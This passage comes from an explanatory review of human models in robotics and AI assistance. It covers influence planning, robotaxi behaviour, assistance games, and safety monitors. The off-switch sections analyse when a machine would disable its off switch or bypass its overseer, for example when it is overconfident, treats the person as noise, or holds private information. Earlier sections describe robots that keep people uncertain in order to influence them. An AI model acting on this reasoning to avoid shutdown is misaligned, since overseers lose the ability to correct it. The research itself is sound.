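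Participants had practised without the autonomous car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skills probably do not explain the change. Sagheb and colleagues concluded that online participants had learned to ignore the car's manoeuvres, and that the drivers had learned to anticipate and avoid them. But the car was meant to hold people up, so they had an unusually strong reason to look for a way past. A car that merged only when it needed to might influence people for longer.

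### Planning around how people learn

Sagheb and colleagues tried to preserve the influence by making the robot harder to predict. They assumed that a person has a belief b about whether the robot wants to avoid collisions, and updates it after each encounter. They then added a reward for leaving the person uncertain:

$$R_R' = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_R(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t) + \lambda\,H(b_{i+1})$$

Here b_{i+1} is the person's belief going into the next encounter, H is entropy, and λ sets the weight of the person's uncertainty in the robot's reward. This method rewards the robot for increasing the person's uncertainty about the robot, unlike Sadigh's probing method, which rewarded a car for reducing its own uncertainty about the driver.

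To test this, Sagheb and colleagues had eleven people walk back and forth across a room to build a tower of blocks while a drone flew across their path. Each person met each of two drones 25 times. The predictable drone always gave way when the person came within a fixed distance. The unpredictable one sometimes gave way sooner and sometimes held its course until the person was closer. The researchers measured each drone's influence by how long it spent reversing to let people pass. The predictable drone reversed for significantly longer (t(327) = 13.02, p < 0.001), a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

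Like the previous test, this one is weakened by treating hundreds of measurements from 11 people as independent. The measure also depends partly on the drone, since a drone that sometimes waits longer before giving way may reverse less in those encounters even if people do not change their behaviour. The study also does not clearly show that the drone's influence fades over repeated encounters. The predictable drone reversed for longer in the last eight encounters than in the first eight, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

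Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, took a more general approach and made people's adaptation part of the human model:

$$u_H^t = \pi_H(x^t, z^t), \qquad z^{t+1} = g_s(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, z^t, \phi^t), \qquad \phi^{t+1} = g_l(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t, \phi^t)$$

The variable z is the person's current strategy, such as driving defensively. The variable φ describes how that strategy changes, for instance whether someone who is cut off becomes more cautious or more aggressive. φ can also change over time. The robot observes neither variable, so it assigns a probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities as the person acts. It then chooses actions for their effect on later encounters as well as the present one.

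Earlier planners are simplified versions of this one. The best-response model leaves out both kinds of change. Other methods let z change but assume it always follows the same rule. Sagheb and colleagues give the example of an air-hockey robot that learned to block in ways that led its opponent towards shots that were easier to stop. In simulations with 50 artificial people, the full model influenced them more often than one of these fixed-rule methods, which had to start learning again whenever someone's rule changed.

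In the main test, 20 people drove in a simulator and met each of three planners 60 times, half of them on a highway and half at an intersection. One planner used the best-response model, another added random noise to the best-response car's movements, and the third used the full model. All three delayed people at first, but only the third still did at the end.

Across all the encounters, drivers made significantly less progress with the full model than with either of the others. The reported statistics imply that the choice of planner explained about 14% of the otherwise unexplained variation in progress on the highway and about 4% at the intersection. The full model also led to fewer collisions at the intersection, but on the highway it did not lead to fewer than the noisy planner did.

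Random noise did not preserve the car's influence, so unpredictability alone is not enough. Yet participants rated the full model as the hardest to predict, even though its reward had no term for confusing them. Planning around what people will learn can therefore make a machine hard for them to predict, and later sections discuss whether that is acceptable. The study shares the limits of the earlier simulator work, since the participants were mostly young men and each drove with one car whose aim was to slow them down.

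Punishment is another way to stop people exploiting a machine. Sagheb and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Cooper and colleagues, which found that robots soon lost their influence in a simple repeated driving task. The study considered punishment as a way to "bully-proof" self-driving cars. In the merge example, the only punishment is to merge in front of a driver who has refused to yield, which means a loss of 100 for the car and 50 for the driver. A real car would need a much milder punishment.

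### What robotaxis show

Millions of robotaxi rides have given people a chance to learn how self-driving cars behave. Most evidence that people exploit the cars' caution is anecdotal. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver, Rojas, who goes first at stop signs even when a Waymo has the right of way, because "that automatic car is gonna stop". Users interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) described cars so cautious that other drivers cut them off. One said that drivers in Wuhan will not necessarily yield. These accounts show that some people take advantage of the cars' caution, but not how many do.

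Video is firmer evidence of what the cars do. *Walking with Robots* (2026) cites an analysis of self-driving cars in real traffic that identified a "halting problem", which researchers have also found in other robots. But a car may halt because its software cannot interpret the situation, so a halt does not prove that people are taking advantage of the car.

Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, told Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". Ludwick said that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco and that cars disrupt traffic when they are too passive. The cars will now, for example, cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported that they had also begun to roll forward at crosswalks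 before a pedestrian had completely cleared the road.

Ludwick's explanation supports the view that excessive caution has downsides, but it does not show that people had learned to exploit the cars. A car that waits too long disrupts traffic even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

Some of the incidents of assertive driving have good evidence. Two police officers in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn in September 2025 and pulled it over, one of them told Bindley. *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) describes a video from San Francisco in which a Waymo tries to get around police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. Other reports rest on one person's impression. A pedestrian named Schreiber told Bindley that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as Schreiber had passed in front of it. This fits the rolling starts that SFist described, but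 Schreiber's account alone cannot establish how often they happen.

People can also disagree about whether an encounter was dangerous. In August 2026, a two-year-old fell in a San Francisco crosswalk and a Waymo stopped within 13 feet (4 metres) of the child, according to the father. He thought the car had nearly hit the child, while Waymo said it would not have hit the child (Maxwell, 2026, *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley*). Both accounts could be right, since a car that is certain to stop in time can still frighten the people in front of it. Soni and Fox's proposed deterrent relies on that kind of discomfort.

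The largest collection of incidents comes from a CNN investigation, which Maxwell summarised in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (2026). CNN reviewed government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos covering hundreds of incidents. In some, Waymo cars allegedly failed to yield to pedestrians. In others, they stalled, blocked emergency crews or froze together during a power cut. The same fleet can therefore be too bold in one situation and too passive in another. Many of the incidents, such as driving into floodwater, did not involve predicting people. Waymo replied that the incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

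Overall crash figures are much more favourable. Waymo told Bindley that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver and had 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Insurance Business' *Robotaxi hooligans* reports 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than for modern cars with driver-assistance systems. Because these figures compare robotaxis with human drivers rather than assertive robotaxis with cautious ones, they cannot show whether the change made the cars safer or more dangerous.

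They also don't show whether assertive cars discourage people from pushing in. Waymo could test this with its recordings, by comparing how often people cut in front of its cars at the same junctions before and after a software update. If the strategic account is right, cutting in should become less common over the following weeks as people learn that the cars no longer always wait. An immediate drop would more likely mean that the new software leaves smaller gaps.

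## People as partners who know the goal better than the machine

Drivers and robotaxis compete for the same gap, and each gains when the other waits, but a household robot or a coding assistant works for the person beside it. That person's actions are its best evidence of what it should be trying to achieve. If someone takes a cup out of a robot's gripper and puts it on another shelf, a robot that models the person as a partner can conclude that it had the wrong shelf, while one that models people as noise just has to deal with a cup in an unexpected place.

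Dragan applies this idea to physical corrections, orders, and even the reward function that an engineer writes for a robot. All of these are inexact evidence about the reward people actually want. For example, an engineer writes a reward function with certain situations in mind, so a robot should rely on it less in others.

### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this position into a game, which researchers now usually call an *assistance game*. It is the general game between a human and a robot with one change: both players receive the human's reward. Only the human knows the parameters θ_H of that reward, and the robot starts with a probability for each possibility. The best pair of policies, π_H for the human and π_R for the robot, maximises

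$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r_H(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_H)\right]$$

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

The game corrects two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the method Sadigh used to learn a driver's reward. First, the ordinary method can lead a robot to adopt the person's reward as its own, so that after watching someone make coffee every morning it learns to seek coffee for itself when it should learn to bring them coffee. Second, the method assumes that people act as if no robot were there, which rules out explaining, demonstrating and answering questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an earlier model of assistance treated the person as part of the environment, so it could not represent their reasons for teaching.

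Sharing a reward removes the conflict of interest, but the person and the assistant must still coordinate. The best pair of policies relies on them agreeing on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is unrealistic. The game also treats the person's goal as fixed, so it leaves out cases where the assistant can change that goal.

### Why people teach

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that doing a task well can be a poor way to teach it. In their example, a person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. The person makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

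Two staples are worth 1.02 and a staple and a paperclip together are worth 1, so a person working alone would make two staples. After seeing that, the robot would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever a paperclip is worth between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would make one of each only if a paperclip were worth exactly 0.5.

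Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared two kinds of demonstration in a simulated navigation task. The expert demonstration went straight to the most rewarding place and stayed there, while the instructive one could visit several rewarding places. Across 500 randomly chosen rewards, the robot did better after the instructive demonstrations. The researchers also varied how rational the robot assumed the person to be. It learned nothing when it assumed random behaviour, because every path was then equally likely whatever the person wanted. It also did badly when it assumed perfect behaviour, because many different rewards have the same best path. It learned most when it assumed the person was noisily rational.

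The demonstrators in that study were algorithms, but people teach in a similar way. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2016) reports two experiments in which people behaved differently when showing a task than when simply doing it. The differences matched a model in which teachers consider what a learner will infer. Even standard inverse reinforcement learning, which does not account for the demonstrator's intent to teach, learned more from people who were showing the task.

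### When a machine misreads teaching

A robot that ignores the possibility that a person is teaching it can also become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example in which a person and a robot add blocks to a stack already two blocks high. The person wants either a low shape, which needs two more blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top. The person places one block, and the robot places the last.

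Suppose the person wants the low shape, to which the robot gives a probability of b, and puts a block at the side. Someone working alone would always do this for the low shape and would do it half the time for the tall one, since the order does not matter. A *literal* robot, which assumes that people act as if they were alone, therefore updates its probability to

$$b' = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

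If b is 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the robot puts the last block on top, completing the tall shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have been certain they wanted the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, nothing the person does can produce the low shape.

A *pragmatic* robot assumes that people choose actions partly for what the robot will infer from them. Someone who wanted the tall shape would do better to start with the top block, because only the tall shape needs it. So when a person starts with a block at the side, the robot infers that they want the low shape and completes that shape, regardless of what it believed before.

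*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) found a large benefit from this kind of reasoning in a simulated kitchen. In one case, the person wants soup but the robot expects salad. The person waits instead of adding spinach, and a pragmatic robot infers soup because someone who wanted salad would have added it. With four possible recipes, a teaching person and a pragmatic robot cooked the right one 97% of the time, while a literal robot and a person who ignored its inferences did so 46% of the time. The comparison changed both the person and the robot, so it does not show how a pragmatic robot would do with someone who isn't teaching.

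*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* addresses that case. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that a pragmatic robot with a person who is not teaching always does worse than a literal robot with a person who is. The block example illustrates this if each of the last two blocks scores +1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong. With b = 0.2, the average scores are:

| | Person ignores the robot | Person teaches |
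|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **Pragmatic robot** | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The pragmatic robot loses points when people who want the tall shape happen to start at the side. In this example, it is the better choice only if more than half of people teach.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that a pragmatic robot is easier to control even when its model of the person is wrong. A person who learns how this robot interprets their actions can get either shape, while a literal robot may leave them no action that gets the one they want. This is a good reason to prefer pragmatic robots when people can learn from a mistake and try again. But the proof covers only tasks in which each goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty, and they did not test the method with people.

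### The off-switch game

Pressing an off switch is also evidence about what a person wants. A machine with a fixed objective usually has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine that is trying to serve a person would leave the switch working. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the machine off.

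Suppose the machine believes that an action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The person knows the true value but makes the wrong decision with probability ε.

| Machine's choice | Average value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for the person | 0.7 × 10 × (1 − ε) − 0.3 × 20 × ε = 7 − 13ε |

Waiting for a person who never errs is worth 7, because the person stops every harmful action and no good ones. If the person errs with probability ε, waiting is worth 7 − 13ε. Acting without waiting is worth 1, so waiting is better when ε is below 6/13, or about 0.46.

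If the machine models the person as tossing a coin, ε is 0.5 and waiting is worth only 0.5. If it assumes some other fixed chance p that the person allows the action, waiting is worth p × 1, which is never more than acting at once. In both models, the off switch is as likely to stop a good action as a bad one. The machine's decision depends on its model of the person, so it would bypass even an excellent overseer if it modelled that overseer as noise.

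Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derived a general formula for the case where the machine's belief about the action's value U is a bell-shaped distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U, the gain from waiting over the machine's best alternative is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C)$$

The slope π′ measures how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's value, and P(C) is the chance that the person overrules the machine's best guess. Waiting cannot help if the person decides at random, because the slope is then zero. When the person's decisions track the value, the gain from waiting also depends on how uncertain the machine is.

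### How much confidence the machine can have

Deference becomes fragile as the machine grows more confident. In the worked example, let q be the probability that the action is good. As long as acting is better than switching off, the machine gains by waiting only if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{2(1-q)}{2-q}$$

The limit is 46% when q is 0.7, about 10% when q is 0.95, and 2% when q is 0.99. A very confident machine therefore defers only to a nearly perfect person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the person first communicates a preference. If the person's rationality is limited, the machine will disable the switch unless it is uncertain about what they want.

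A machine is sometimes right to bypass a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off. The same reasoning is dangerous when the machine misjudges its own reliability or the person's. Designers cannot solve this by making the machine as uncertain as possible, because that would make it much less useful. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when the machine had more actions to choose from.

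Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this relies on programmers getting the machine's beliefs right. If they leave out the possibility that the action is harmful, then q is 1, the limit on ε is zero, and the machine treats any attempt to switch it off as a mistake. Carey argues for machines that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as one small, verified module working correctly.

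*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that infers what they want can always do better than one that follows orders literally. The paper also studies how this advantage shrinks when the robot has the wrong model of what people care about or how rational they are. As a compromise, it proposes a robot that sometimes disobeys but errs on the side of obedience. Carey's objection is a strong reason to exempt shutdown commands from that compromise, because a machine cannot use its beliefs to correct for a possibility those beliefs rule out.

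A machine might have other ways to learn what people want. If it could find out for itself whether the action was good, it would get the full 7 without the person, compared with 5.7 from waiting for someone who errs 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide alone.

### When the machine knows things the person does not

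The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) dropped this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* and found that a machine may bypass even a perfectly rational person. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

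| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person learns nothing about the code. Their best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code would be worth −1 on average, and to allow it on version 2.0. This gives an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 over all four cases. The pair does better if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The person then knows that any code they are asked about is newer, so they can refuse it on version 1.0 and allow it on version 2.0, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4.

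If the assistant could tell the person everything it had observed, it could always defer without lowering the payoff. But Garber and colleagues found that partial improvements in communication can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three versions of the system, telling the person the full version number instead of only its first digit had this effect, while the average payoff rose from 1 to 4/3. Allowing the assistant to send more messages can also have this effect.

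Although the person gets a higher payoff here when the assistant doesn't ask, Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff function may not capture everything the person cares about, in which case maximising it by avoiding oversight could do harm. They do not know how common such cases are in practice. Their model also has a single round and no penalty for asking. In the earlier example, waiting for a person who errs 10% of the time gains 4.7 over acting at once, so the assistant would have no reason to ask if the interruption lowered the payoff by more than that.

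### From small games to working assistants

For years, researchers could solve only very small assistance games, because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation exponentially by using the fact that the person already knows the goal. Even so, most games had about ten possible goals or fewer.

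*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house in the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The assistant gains a point for each correct block and loses one for each incorrect block. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict both the finished house and the person's next action, and uses these predictions to search through possible sequences of actions.

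The assistant also needed a realistic human model to practise with. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games by five people and compared several models, including these three:

| Human model | Prediction error (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly noisy-rational | 12.2 | 99% |
| Imitation | 1.9 | 41% |
| Imitation plus planning | 2.0 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

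The noisy-rational model built far more efficiently than real people, while the imitation model accumulated small errors that slowed it down. Combining imitation with planning gave the best overall match to real people, and such combined models produced the best assistants. With a combined model simulating the person, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and cut the person's building actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, much as developers first train chatbots on examples of good answers, built only 3%.

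Sixteen people then each built a house alone and with three different helpers, in varying order and without knowing which helper was which. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, against 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for an expert human. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. After someone broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them. A model that treats people as moving obstacles would provide no basis for connecting the broken blocks with the rest of the wall.

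This is the best evidence so far that the approach can work with real people on a task with many possible goals, though the sample is small and the task is a game. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because Laidlaw and colleagues fixed the simulated person before they trained the assistant. The two therefore could not develop signals together, as the full assistance game allows. The study also did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on people's ratings, which is the usual next step in training chatbots.

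Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to language assistants by treating each message as an action. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant trained this way would have a reason to ask questions when a request was unclear. Its training would depend on simulated users, which often behave differently from real ones.

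*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) develops a similar game for language assistants that can ask a question before they act. The assistant represents the user's goal in words and predicts what a user with that goal would say. To make the test more realistic, the simulated users differ from the assistant's model of them. The test therefore allows for some error in that model, but not necessarily for the errors the assistant would make with real people.

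## Safety when the model of the person is wrong

Any model of people will be wrong about some of them, and the harm depends on the direction of the error. In the merge example, a car that wrongly predicts that a driver will keep speed loses 10 points by waiting, while a car that wrongly predicts that the driver will yield loses 100 in a crash. Predicting people's responses lets a machine use smaller gaps, which exposes it to more errors of the second kind. In the Berkeley doctoral thesis *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) warns that robots may confidently plan unsafe movements if they rely blindly on human models learned from data.

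A machine could avoid these errors by never relying on anyone's cooperation, but such caution causes other problems. In one of Bajcsy's examples, a robot that allows for everything a person might do has to leave the area. A car that stalls disrupts traffic and may tempt people to take risks in front of it, though the evidence for that temptation is mostly anecdotal.

Much of the recent work is on compromises in which the machine relies on a predicted response only while the person's behaviour fits the prediction.

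### Forecasts that widen after a surprise

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, reinterpreted the rationality coefficient β as the robot's confidence in its own model of the person. For example, someone who walks around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see is behaving sensibly, but the robot's model no longer explains their path. The robot assigns a probability to each possible value of β and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions, as Sadigh's probing car did with a driver's possible rewards. Its forecast averages the predictions for each value of β, weighted by these probabilities. When the person does something that was unlikely under the model, low values of β gain weight and the forecast spreads out.

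Suppose the merging car starts with a 95% belief that β = 0.2 and a 5% belief that β = 0.02. A driver then maintains their speed when the car tries to merge, and the car backs off in time.

| | Belief in β = 0.2 | Belief in β = 0.02 | Predicted chance of yielding | Value of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 95% | 5% | 98.6% | +8.5 |
| After | 0.4% | 99.6% | 73% | −20 |

One observation is enough because the two values of β give such different predictions. With β = 0.2, the chance that a driver keeps speed against a merging car is about 1 in 18,000, and with β = 0.02 it is 27%. The car now waits, since merging is worthwhile only if the driver is more than 91% likely to yield. A car with β fixed at 0.2 would try the same merge again.

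If the car used Bayes' rule alone, it would have to observe drivers yielding to 20 merges in a row before merging became worthwhile again. Fisac and colleagues keep old evidence from affecting the belief for so long by letting the belief drift slowly back towards equal weights. At equal weights, the predicted chance of yielding is 86%, and three yields would then raise it above 91%.

To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. The quadcopter accepted plans with an estimated collision probability of up to 1%. When people walked straight to a goal the robot knew, adapting β made little difference. When they stepped around a coffee spill the robot hadn't seen, the adaptive robot kept further away from them and arrived sooner than robots with β fixed at 0.05 or 10. When they headed for an unknown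 goal, it kept a similar distance but arrived several seconds earlier. The team also flew a real quadcopter around a walking person.

The safety guarantee combines a worst-case limit on how far the quadcopter can stray from its planned path with the predicted probabilities of where the person will be, so it is only as reliable as those probabilities. The quadcopter also underestimates the risk of a whole path, because it uses the highest collision probability at any single moment. If the risk were 1% at each of ten independent moments, the total would be almost 10%, but the quadcopter would count it as 1%. Fisac and colleagues reply that a person's successive positions are closely related and that the quadcopter keeps replanning as the risk becomes clearer.

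They also assumed that people do not react to the robot, and recorded walkers could not have reacted. In a merge, the forecast widens only after the driver does something unexpected, which may leave too little time to back off. Faster computation would help, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) pursues it.

Lowering β also does not fix the noisy-rational model's main defect. Even at β = 0, the model gives a driver who has not seen the car a 50% chance of yielding. In a task where going ahead is worthwhile whenever that chance is above 40%, no value of β would stop the machine.

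### Worst-case checks that use a model of the driver

A safety monitor is a separate program that takes over from the planner when a collision is about to become unavoidable. The strictest monitors allow for anything the other driver could physically do. They compute the situations in which a driver trying to crash could cause a collision whatever the car did.

This unsafe set depends heavily on what the driver might do. In an invented example, a self-driving car follows another car, both at 20 metres per second. The self-driving car can brake at 6 metres per second squared and the car in front at 8, so they need 33.3 and 25 metres to stop. Ignoring reaction time, any gap below 8.3 metres is unsafe. If the monitor assumes that the driver in front will not brake harder than 7, the minimum safe gap falls to 4.8 metres. The monitor would then let the self-driving car follow at 6 metres, where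 it will crash if the driver in front brakes at 8.

Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, used a leader-follower game to decide which actions to rule out. Their monitor does not assume that the person follows. It estimates whether the driver is leading or following, together with β, from the last two seconds of driving. It then keeps the set L of action sequences that the model considers likely enough, and guards against everything between the smallest and largest action in them:

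$$L = \{\mathbf{u}_H : P(\mathbf{u}_H \mid x, \mathbf{u}_R) > \epsilon\}, \qquad \tilde{\mathcal{U}}_H = \Big[\min_{\mathbf{u}_H \in L} u_H,\ \max_{\mathbf{u}_H \in L} u_H\Big]$$

With ε at 0.001, the monitor ignores only very unlikely sequences. If the driver stops behaving as the game predicts, β falls, the monitor includes more sequences, and the unsafe set grows back towards the full worst case.

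Tian and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated drivers at a roundabout. One responded as the game predicts, while the other was distracted and kept the same controls throughout.

| Safety monitor | Override rate, responsive driver | Override rate, distracted driver | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full worst case | 23.3 | 42.1 | None |
| Game model with confidence check | 4.7 | 41.7 | None |
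| Game model without confidence check | Not reported | 11.3 | 25% |
| Confidence check, but driver assumed to ignore the car | 24.7 | Not reported | None |

The game model and the confidence check are both necessary. Without the check, the monitor predicted that the distracted driver would respond, and a quarter of the encounters ended in a collision. Without the game model, the monitor had no way to account for a cooperative driver making room, so its confidence stayed low and it intervened about as often as the worst-case monitor.

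The guarantee holds only if the driver's real acceleration and steering stay within the inferred limits and the car's sensors are accurate. A driver who cooperates for two seconds and then swerves could break the guarantee. The tests had no collisions, but this is limited evidence because each test had only 20 encounters.

Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 recorded encounters between pairs of human drivers. Their monitor flagged fewer of these as unsafe than the worst-case monitor did, but it still flagged some, as did a version that knew in advance the range of each driver's actual movements. Real drivers therefore accept some situations that even the better-informed version flags. The recordings alone don't show whether the drivers were taking risks or the monitor was too strict.

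### Influencing people only when there is a way out

A monitor can stop a dangerous attempt to influence someone, but it does not help the planner find a safe one. Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024), in *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, combined the two tasks. In a *reach-avoid game*, the robot tries to reach a goal without a collision while an imaginary opponent tries to prevent this. The value of a situation x is

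$$V(x) = \max\Big\{g(x),\ \min\big\{\ell(x),\ \min_{u_R}\ \max_{u_H \in\, \mathcal{U}_H(\mathbf{u}_R)} V(x')\big\}\Big\}$$

where g is positive in a collision, ℓ is zero or negative at the goal, and x′ is the next situation. If V(x) is zero or negative, the robot can reach its goal safely whatever the opponent does.

The opponent can choose only from 𝒰_H(**u**_R), the actions that a prediction network rates as likely given the robot's plan **u**_R. If reaching for a bottle will probably make the person choose a mug, the robot can use that, but it must still have a safe response to every other action in the set. The situation x also includes the robot's current beliefs about the person, so the robot plans for how those beliefs may change.

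Pandya and colleagues tested their method, SLIDE, in a simulation where a person's arm and a robot's arm reached for two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person preferred a different type of object from the one the robot seemed to be reaching for. Each row below covers 1,000 trials.

| Robot's method | Person | Collisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | Can be influenced | 28.5% | 3.5 s |
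| Worst-case opponent | Can be influenced | 1.4% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction that ignores the robot's plan | Can be influenced | 1.5% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | Can be influenced | 1.9% | 1.9 s |
| SLIDE | Never changes goal | 1.8% | 2.0 s |
| SLIDE | Heads for the robot's object | 3.8% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was about a quarter faster than the other two safe methods. Its collision rate was slightly higher, at 19 collisions in 1,000 trials against 14, but that difference could easily be due to chance. When a stubborn person didn't respond to the robot's attempts to influence them, the robot chose another object.

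The guarantee assumes that the person's next action is always in the set that the network considers likely. When the person headed for the robot's object, the opposite of what the network had learned, collisions doubled. Even with people like those in the training data, SLIDE's actions were not proven safe, because a neural network approximated V and nobody verified the result. Exact solutions are impractical for a problem with 39 dimensions. The approximation is also why the worst-case method had collisions. Pandya and colleagues suggest formally verifying the learned values and switching to the worst-case method when predictions are poor.

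### Equilibria that survive small deviations

A planner that computes an equilibrium also risks choosing one that is ideal if everyone keeps to it but disastrous if a few people do not. In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) give the example of a father and daughter who want to cross the road as a self-driving vehicle approaches. The vehicle can maintain its speed, decelerate or stop, and the family can wait or cross. In the equilibrium that is best for the vehicle, it maintains its speed and the family waits. If the family crosses anyway, the payoffs are −50 for the vehicle and −100 for the family, the worst outcome in the game.

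In a *strategically robust equilibrium*, each side chooses the best strategy against the worst behaviour within a certain distance of what it expects. The distance ε here is the largest share of cases in which the other side might do something else. If a player expects one particular action from the other side, each of its own actions a is worth

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,u(a, \text{expected action}) + \varepsilon\,\min_{b} u(a, b)$$

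At ε = 0, a robust equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium, and at ε = 1, each side prepares for the worst. Once ε reaches 3%, no robust equilibrium has the vehicle maintaining speed. From 11% to 65%, the only robust equilibrium is for the vehicle to decelerate while the family waits. Above 65%, the vehicle stops and the family waits, so neither moves.

The same formula gives a less reassuring result for the merge example. Below 3.9%, both pure equilibria remain. Between 3.9% and 9.1%, the only one left is that the car merges and the driver yields, because even a small chance of a merge makes it too risky for the driver to keep speed. Above 9.1%, the car waits and the driver yields, which is a standstill. The vehicle in Lanzetti and colleagues' game avoids a standstill over a wide range because decelerating has little downside if the family waits and limits the harm if it crosses. A merging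 car would need a similar option, such as moving towards the lane marking before crossing it.

The protection depends on choosing a large enough ε and getting the payoffs right. It also assumes that people guard against deviations the same way the machine does. Lanzetti and colleagues suggest that most human drivers would slow down in the vehicle's position, but they base this on calculations, not observations of drivers.

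### People who have not noticed, or who expect the car to stop

Small deviations are a poor description of someone who has not seen the car. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2023), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, model such people with a danger awareness coefficient, written here as κ, which is either 0 or 1. A person chooses the action that minimises

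$$C_{\text{goal}}(u_H) + \kappa\, C_{\text{danger}}(u_H)$$

The robot estimates a parameter, κ, from how the person moves. κ is 1 if the person cares about both reaching their goal and avoiding the robot, and 0 if they care only about the goal. People with κ = 0 include those who have not noticed the robot, children who do not recognise the danger, and adults who think keeping a safe distance is the robot's job.

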